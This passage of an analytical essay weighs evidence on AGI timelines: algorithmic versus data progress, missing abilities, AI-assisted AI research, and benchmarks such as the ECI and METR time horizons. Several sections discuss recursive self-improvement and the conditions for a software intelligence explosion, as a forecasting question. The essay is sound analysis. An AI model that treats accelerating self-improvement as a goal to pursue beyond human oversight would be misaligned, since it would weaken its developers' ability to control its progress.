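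The largest transformer in the experiments behind these numbers had only 29 million parameters, and the team had to extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude to reach the typical 2023 level. Researchers have also put far more effort into learning how to scale transformers than LSTMs, so a well-tuned LSTM might do better. On the other hand, the study assumes a constant twofold gain from one popular design, in which only part of the model works on each token. Forethought cites two studies in which that gain grows with scale, to 7-fold at 10²² FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10²⁰ in the other. By contrast, filtering out poor training text seems to help small runs but may hurt very large ones.

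### How much is better data

Better data probably explains a good deal of the remaining progress. Ho notes that tenfold annual progress would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, yet the two designs aren't that different. The training text changed more. Developers used to train on lightly sorted web pages and now spend billions of dollars on expert-written, filtered and AI-generated material.

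*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* includes a rough check. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019, and seven years later the programmer Andrej Karpathy matched its score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73. One plausible way to divide that 600-fold saving is 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from better learning methods, 2.5-fold from engineering and 8-fold from data. These are guesses chosen to fit the total, but they show that the saving can be explained without hundreds of clever new algorithms. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tried to separate the effects of data and algorithms by experiment, and concluded that data accounts for most of the progress in pretraining. Their experiment didn't cover reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, though they say it produced many of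 the gains of the past two years.

### What this does to arguments from hardware

These findings weaken the claim that algorithms can replace hardware. Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months for developers whose compute kept growing, but would have doubled only every 13 months with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The calculation uses an earlier version of the LSTM study, which had larger totals. Nearly all of the gain at fixed compute came from the switch to transformers. If chips, power or money ran short, algorithmic progress would probably slow too, and the right-hand column of the earlier table is too optimistic.

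Hardware alone does not determine progress either. By the same extrapolation, a developer still using LSTMs in 2023 would have needed hundreds of times as much computing to match an early transformer of typical size, and an even larger multiple to match one trained with as much compute as GPT-4. No company could have bought enough computing for the second comparison. Progress has also continued without larger training runs. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because it concentrated on the later stages of training.

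Dettmers's limits would leave room for better methods too. Even if scaling stops at the end of 2027, researchers could immediately use a method they discover later in a very large run, where it might help far more than in a small one. Forethought thinks scale dependence could justify expecting faster progress at constant compute, because very large runs may allow methods that nobody could have noticed at smaller sizes. This is possible, but it justifies wider uncertainty more than optimism, since experience with smaller runs is little evidence of how many such methods exist.

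### The argument that an ability is missing

So far, a better method has meant one that reaches the same result with less computing. Some people think AGI needs an ability that today's methods can't produce at any scale, such as learning continually on the job or mastering a task from a few examples, which is central to Chollet's definition of intelligence. If they are right, A is undefined for AGI, because no amount of computing with today's methods would produce it. Effective compute could then grow for decades without bringing AGI closer, and a chart of effective compute would not show this.

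The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel bases the argument on what AI companies buy. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he describes an industry that builds practice environments to teach models how to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. People don't need to rehearse every program they might use. Patel reasons that these environments are pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI isn't imminent if they won't. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he adds that it isn't clear that models have become much better at learning from little data in training. Companies have mostly given them more and better data.

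Patel considers two outcomes, but others are possible. A company might pay to teach a model Excel because the skill brings in customers this year, even if it expects to have models that learn better in three years. Models might also acquire enough skills in advance to do most economically valuable work, which would meet the definition in OpenAI's charter but not Chollet's. Patel's argument is most convincing for definitions that require a system to handle work nobody has prepared it for.

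One reply is that researchers may find the missing idea soon. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander applies Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will probably last about t more. It gives the chance that the wait ends within y years as

P = y / (y + t)

The transformer is nine years old, so there is a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, there is a 25% chance within about five years. He expects the actual wait to be shorter because the number of AI researchers has grown so fast. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but most of that time was spent scaling up, and companies now have the computers ready.

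This is a good answer to people who conclude that AGI is far away because it needs a new idea, but it is weak evidence that AGI is near. The same formula gives a 23% chance of waiting more than 30 years for an advance comparable to the transformer, and a 35% chance for one comparable to deep learning. The next big advance might also not provide the ability that current AI lacks, or AGI might need several advances. Alexander argues that if progress with language models stalled, companies would test the alternatives they already know about and break through within months, but this assumes that one of those alternatives works.

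Another reply is that scale has made apparently useless ideas important before. Ho suggests that training a model as small as GPT-2 to reason at length would have been a waste of time, yet such training became very important for much larger models. Forethought gives a likely reason: reinforcement learning can only reward successes, so a model has to succeed occasionally before it can improve. GPT-6 Astra can work out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical person, which is further evidence that today's methods can produce quick learning, at least within a session. But Astra lacks the human ability to keep what it learns, and past successes don't guarantee that more scale will provide it.

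Finding a missing idea could also make AGI arrive sooner than hardware trends suggest. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* predicts a different kind of AI that learns more as a brain does, needs very little compute and reaches AGI suddenly. *Foom and doom 1* makes the case for this view, and a comment on it says that 3 × 10²³ FLOP, perhaps as much as a human brain performs in a lifetime, costs about $200,000 and should cost about $30,000 in five years. If such a method exists, the world has had enough compute for some time, and a shortage of chips or electricity would not prevent AGI. But nobody can say how likely anyone is to find the method.

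### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

AI systems could help to find better methods, whether small savings or a new way of learning. Google DeepMind has given two rather different accounts of how much this already happens. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant speed-up. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the report found that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

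On November 29, Google DeepMind's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) lists the tasks AI helps with as designing models, adjusting settings, generating training data and finding bugs. Kavukcuoglu didn't say that the process runs without people.

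The two accounts are partly compatible. If improvements get harder to find each year, AI could do a large share of the work while progress only keeps its old pace. Developers could also release models more often without improving them faster. The October finding is better evidence about speed because it rests on a measured trend, while Kavukcuoglu gave a general judgement in an interview. But a few weeks of new models could have changed that trend, and a steady index can't show how fast progress would have been without AI's help.

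There are some signs that work at OpenAI has sped up. Epoch AI found that contributors to Codex, the company's coding tool, completed very demanding pieces of code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later. But writing code is only one part of research, and a researcher who codes four times as fast may still have to wait for chips to run experiments.

### Whether research can outrun its computers

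Forecasters who expect a "software intelligence explosion" think AI could improve itself at an accelerating rate on a fixed stock of chips. Their models depend on r, the return to research. If each doubling of cumulative research effort multiplies the efficiency of AI methods by 2^r, and AI's research output rises in proportion to that efficiency, then each doubling of effort takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. With r = 1.5, each doubling takes 29% less time than the last, so progress accelerates. With r = 0.5, each doubling takes 41% more time, so progress slows.

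Existing estimates of r range from below 1 to above 1. Ho thinks many of them assume too little algorithmic progress, and correcting this would raise r. But they also credit researchers with gains that came from larger training runs, and correcting that would lower it.

Researchers also need chips to run experiments. If a method's value appears only in large runs, even a million AI researchers can't identify the best ideas by testing them on small models. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 and has described many innovations that looked good at small scale but disappointed at large scale. More compute therefore lets researchers run more experiments and makes the best methods easier to identify in each one. This supports the assumption, in Whitfill and colleagues' forecast, that a slowdown in compute would also slow research.

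However, very capable AI systems doing research might need fewer experiments, or might find improvements that work at any scale. Improving data and practice environments may also depend less on huge test runs, and Patel and Han say that automated research could speed up progress on data considerably. Ho doubts that many large improvements can still be found with little compute, because human researchers would probably have found them already. He leans towards thinking an intelligence explosion won't happen, but gives about a 15% chance to five orders of magnitude of algorithmic progress in one year.

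Extra chips might not remove every obstacle either. Epoch AI's Phil Trammell argues that even millions of automated researchers would have to divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. If one experiment has to finish before anyone can design the next, adding researchers won't shorten the wait.

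## What benchmarks and tests of real work can show

Testing for an ability that AGI needs can show whether today's AI lacks it, which a chart of effective compute can't. If someone claims that no language model will ever do a certain task, a single language model that does it refutes the claim. Growth in hardware can't refute it, because a sceptic can always reply that the extra computing will make no difference.

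Failing a test is much weaker evidence than passing one. Someone could reasonably have concluded from the first ARC-AGI-3 scores that language models can't work out unfamiliar rules, but GPT-6 Astra showed otherwise within months. Its success had no bearing on the separate claim about lasting memory. Most definitions of AGI require many abilities at once, so each success removes only one argument that AGI is impossible.

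To estimate a date for AGI from test results, a forecaster needs a score that counts as AGI, a trend steady enough to extend, and tasks that represent real work. The two best-known measures for this purpose are the Epoch Capabilities Index and the "time horizon" of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

Few benchmarks stay useful long enough to show a trend. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too close to the top to be told apart. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

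Tests also stop being useful for other reasons. SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix reported problems in real software, was for a time a standard measure of programming ability. According to Epoch AI's page on the test, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the test had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the automatic checks that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

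The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks, so it doesn't depend on any one test. Epoch AI links the benchmarks through models that took several of them. For example, if GPT-4 and GPT-5 both took an old test, and GPT-5 and a 2026 model both took a new one, Epoch can use GPT-5's results to help estimate how much harder the new test is. It can then compare GPT-4 with the 2026 model, even though they have no test in common.

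Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method. In essence, the score they expect from a model is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. A computer looks for the values that best fit all the known scores. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

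The formula also shows why benchmarks saturate so quickly. Suppose that D is 150, a is 0.1, and the best model starts at 150. At the index's recent pace of 14 points a year, the best benchmark score would go from 50% to 80% in the first year, to 94% in the second and to 98.5% in the third. Capability would rise as much in the third year as in the first, but the score would rise by less than 5 percentage points instead of 30. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates the resulting loss of precision with a hypothetical GPT-6. If the model scores 95% on one test, its estimated ECI is 176, give or take 4, while a lower score on the test gives an estimate of 161.6, give or take 0.75.

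The units are arbitrary, with the scale set by Epoch so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5, at medium reasoning effort, scores 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart report in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. Growth of 14 points a year from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 would have given about 168 by then, so the latest models are ahead of the trend.

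The choice of method also matters most at the top of the scale. In the formula, a score of exactly 100% would require infinite capability, so anyone fitting it has to replace perfect scores with slightly lower ones. If *a* is 0.1, replacing 100% with 99% puts the model 46 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while replacing it with 99.9% puts it 69 points above. The model's scores on other benchmarks reduce this effect but don't eliminate it. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) presents a new version with better-justified uncertainty estimates, but *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) points out that this version has the same problem.

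A single index makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and they do. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank models and finds a median correlation of 0.79 between tests of the same kind and 0.68 between tests of different kinds. This is good evidence that the index measures something broader than skill at one type of test. Some of the correlation probably arises because newer models are better at almost everything, the same difficulty that Krakauer found with a general factor in AI. The benchmarks could also all leave out the same abilities, which correlations among them would not reveal.

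### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

METR's time horizon has a more intuitive unit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to do each task and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, usually six times each, and fits a curve for the chance of success. The curve has the form

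p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a task takes people, and b is how sharply the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

An agent with a long horizon can still be unreliable on much shorter tasks. If b is 1 and h is 40 hours, the agent succeeds 80% of the time on 10-hour tasks, but reaches 99% only on tasks of about 24 minutes. METR publishes horizons for 50% and 80% but not 99%, because measuring the 99% horizon would require many more short tasks, and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

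The horizon describes how hard a task is, and when agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, some of which an agent completes every time and others never. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task would take a new hire two hours but might take someone who already knew the code much less.

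METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228. The time horizon's doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

Cotra, who made the biological anchors forecast and now works at METR, found the recent pace hard to predict even a few months ahead. In January 2026, when the record time horizon was about five hours, she expected it to reach 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR soon estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's tasks had become too easy to measure the best models precisely, and by May METR warned on its website that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable.

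METR added much longer tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models including GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. A working week is about 40 hours, near the top of Cotra's range, although the set of tasks has changed since her forecast.

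### No score marks the arrival of AGI

Neither measure has a point at which AGI begins. Giving people the same benchmarks would not locate one on the ECI, because people and models are good at different things. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that most people get nearly full marks on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI and do little better than chance on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, while many models do the reverse. No single scale can put people above those models on one test and below them on the other, so the essay uses four. Epoch can translate an ECI of 200 into expected scores on each benchmark, but not into a share of the economy's work.

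The time horizon looks more promising because it measures tasks by how long they take people, and it is often used to predict when AGI will arrive. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers and businesspeople sharing the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. *METR time horizons now 10x year* infers a median of three years to AGI from the recent rate of growth, though it also predicts that growth will slow.

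The table gives three possible thresholds for how long a task an AGI would have to manage. It shows when the horizon would reach each one, starting from 40 hours in September 2026.

| Length of task at 50% success | If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months | If it doubles every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | April 2027 | October 2027 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | May 2028 | autumn 2029 |
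| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | December 2029 | mid-2032 |

At the faster rate, setting the threshold for AGI at a career instead of a month makes the projected date almost three years later. METR's data give no reason to choose one row over another. Many jobs consist mostly of short tasks, so a system with a horizon of a week might do most of the work in some offices if it were reliable enough. But a system with a horizon of a year in programming might still be unable to teach a class. METR says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can automate all jobs, partly because most jobs involve other people and have goals that a computer can't score.

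### How steady the trend is

Adding or removing tasks changes the trend. For models since 2023, the horizon's doubling time was 165 days with the old set of tasks and 131 days with the new one. The estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated how long the rest would take.

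*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examined how much errors in the human times could matter. An error as large as the typical difference between people would make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. That is only 1.2 doublings, so it would move the dates in the table by about four months at the faster rate. No version of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%, but the doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

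Doublings of the time horizon may also not all be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, from May 2024, had a horizon of about six minutes, so some of the rapid growth since 2024 came from this easier range, but that can't explain the continued fast growth in 2026, when the best models were already well past it.

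The ECI has a similar weakness, because a difference of 14 points may not mean the same amount of ability at every level. *General capability* argues that benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better but not how much better, so they can't show whether progress is speeding up. That is a good reason for caution about the rise from 6 to 14 points a year that came with reasoning models. But the time horizon, which uses a different unit, also grew faster after 2024, so an uneven scale alone is unlikely to explain both changes.

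Progress at Anthropic shows signs of further acceleration. METR studied the company's scores on its own version of the index and estimated that progress had nearly doubled in speed, according to EconoTimes in *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a wide uncertainty range, from about 1.3-fold to 3-fold. METR thinks AI's help with research probably explains most of the change. Outsiders can't easily check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

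The dates in the table are too late if AI is speeding up research, and too early if compute growth slows, as Whitfill and colleagues expect. The past trend can't show which effect will be larger, because neither affected it much before 2025.

### Tests closer to real work

METR's original tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic checks of the results. This makes them fair to people and machines but unlike most jobs, where much of the difficulty can be working out what somebody wants.

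Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes how Epoch AI tested six models in November on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's own index, so even the best combined benchmark score does not guarantee acceptable work. However, the test covered only one small research organisation, whose staff are probably better at their work than the median worker. A model could fall short of them and still meet a lower standard such as "Competent AGI".

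Programming offers a more direct comparison between kinds of test. The coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0 in October 2026 to grade AI-written changes by whether the people who maintain a project would accept them. A change can pass every automatic check and still be clumsy or solve the wrong problem. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best score, 49.1%, in Anthropic's announcement of the model. That leaves far more room for improvement than older tests on which leading models score close to the maximum. It doesn't mean that the model is half as good as a person, because maintainers also turn down plenty of changes by human programmers.

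METR's November update includes tasks that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

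Leading models are therefore very uneven. Astra formalised a proof about the equations of fluid flow, and OpenAI says it has helped to solve other long-standing mathematical problems. We would expect a person with that much ability to be able to write a usable plan for an experiment too, but current AI systems can evidently have one skill without the other. The proof shows that language models can contribute to advanced mathematics, but we can infer little from it about when they will be able to do an ordinary research assistant's job.

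### Robots

For definitions of AGI that include physical work, the relevant tests are of robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested whether general-purpose models could control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. With so few attempts, chance alone could have moved this result by about 10 points either way. It is still striking for a model made mainly for text and software, though a simulation leaves out worn joints, slippery objects and much else that makes real robots fail.

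Google DeepMind demonstrated a real robot in the same month. Its announcement, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), reports that a humanoid running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This shows that a humanoid can do some useful factory work, but the success rate is less impressive for unattended work. If failures are independent, the robot has only a 50% chance of completing 17 attempts without a failure.

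Neither of these tests comes close to showing that a machine could do the job of Nilsson's housekeeping cleaner. Astra attempted ten kinds of task but failed at more than a third of its attempts. The factory robot was much more reliable, but at one kind of work, in a place where the parts and layout are largely predictable. A cleaner has to do many kinds of task reliably, in a different house every day. The tests also don't answer Dettmers's economic objection, because a success rate doesn't show what the robot costs per part packed.

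### From tasks a computer can check to the rest

Many sceptics accept the gains on benchmarks but doubt, with good reason, that they extend to other work. Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reward success. It is much harder to use when success is hard to define or takes months to show, as in choosing a direction for research. Benchmark designers also prefer tasks that a computer can check, so models are improving most on the tasks that are easiest to measure.

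In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues from AI companies' data that the resulting gap is huge. OpenAI and Google have published figures on how well their models do on tasks from their own staff. At 80% success, Naam finds that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's for the same models. By his numbers, the internal horizons are only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

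OpenAI agrees that its models do worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original ones. But the size of the gap depends on what employees ask for, and one objection Naam lists is that some of the tasks may be impossible. If more than a fifth of them were, no system could reach 80% success at any task length, and the horizon would reflect the requests more than the model. Naam could answer that a good employee would notice an impossible request and say so. Employees may also hand over harder work as models improve, which would hide some of the progress.

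Another reply is that AI is improving at judgment too, from a lower starting point. METR rated tests that AI designed a year ago "clearly below the bar", and rates those of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", though its staff found none of them useful. Earlier METR research found exponential growth in areas other than software, though the levels differed widely. This counts against the idea that progress stops where work can't be checked automatically. It doesn't establish how fast judgment is improving, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks that require judgment to remain hard to measure.

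The rate at which performance on real tasks improves matters more than the present gap. A 33-fold gap is five doublings, so if performance on real tasks grew as fast as the benchmark horizon, it would trail by about 18 months. Naam says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. Going from 12-minute tasks to tasks that take a working year requires about 13 doublings, which would take four years at one doubling every 3.6 months and eight years at half that speed. Four months of figures from one company are too few to choose between those rates, and Anthropic, whose model holds the ECI record, has not published comparable data.
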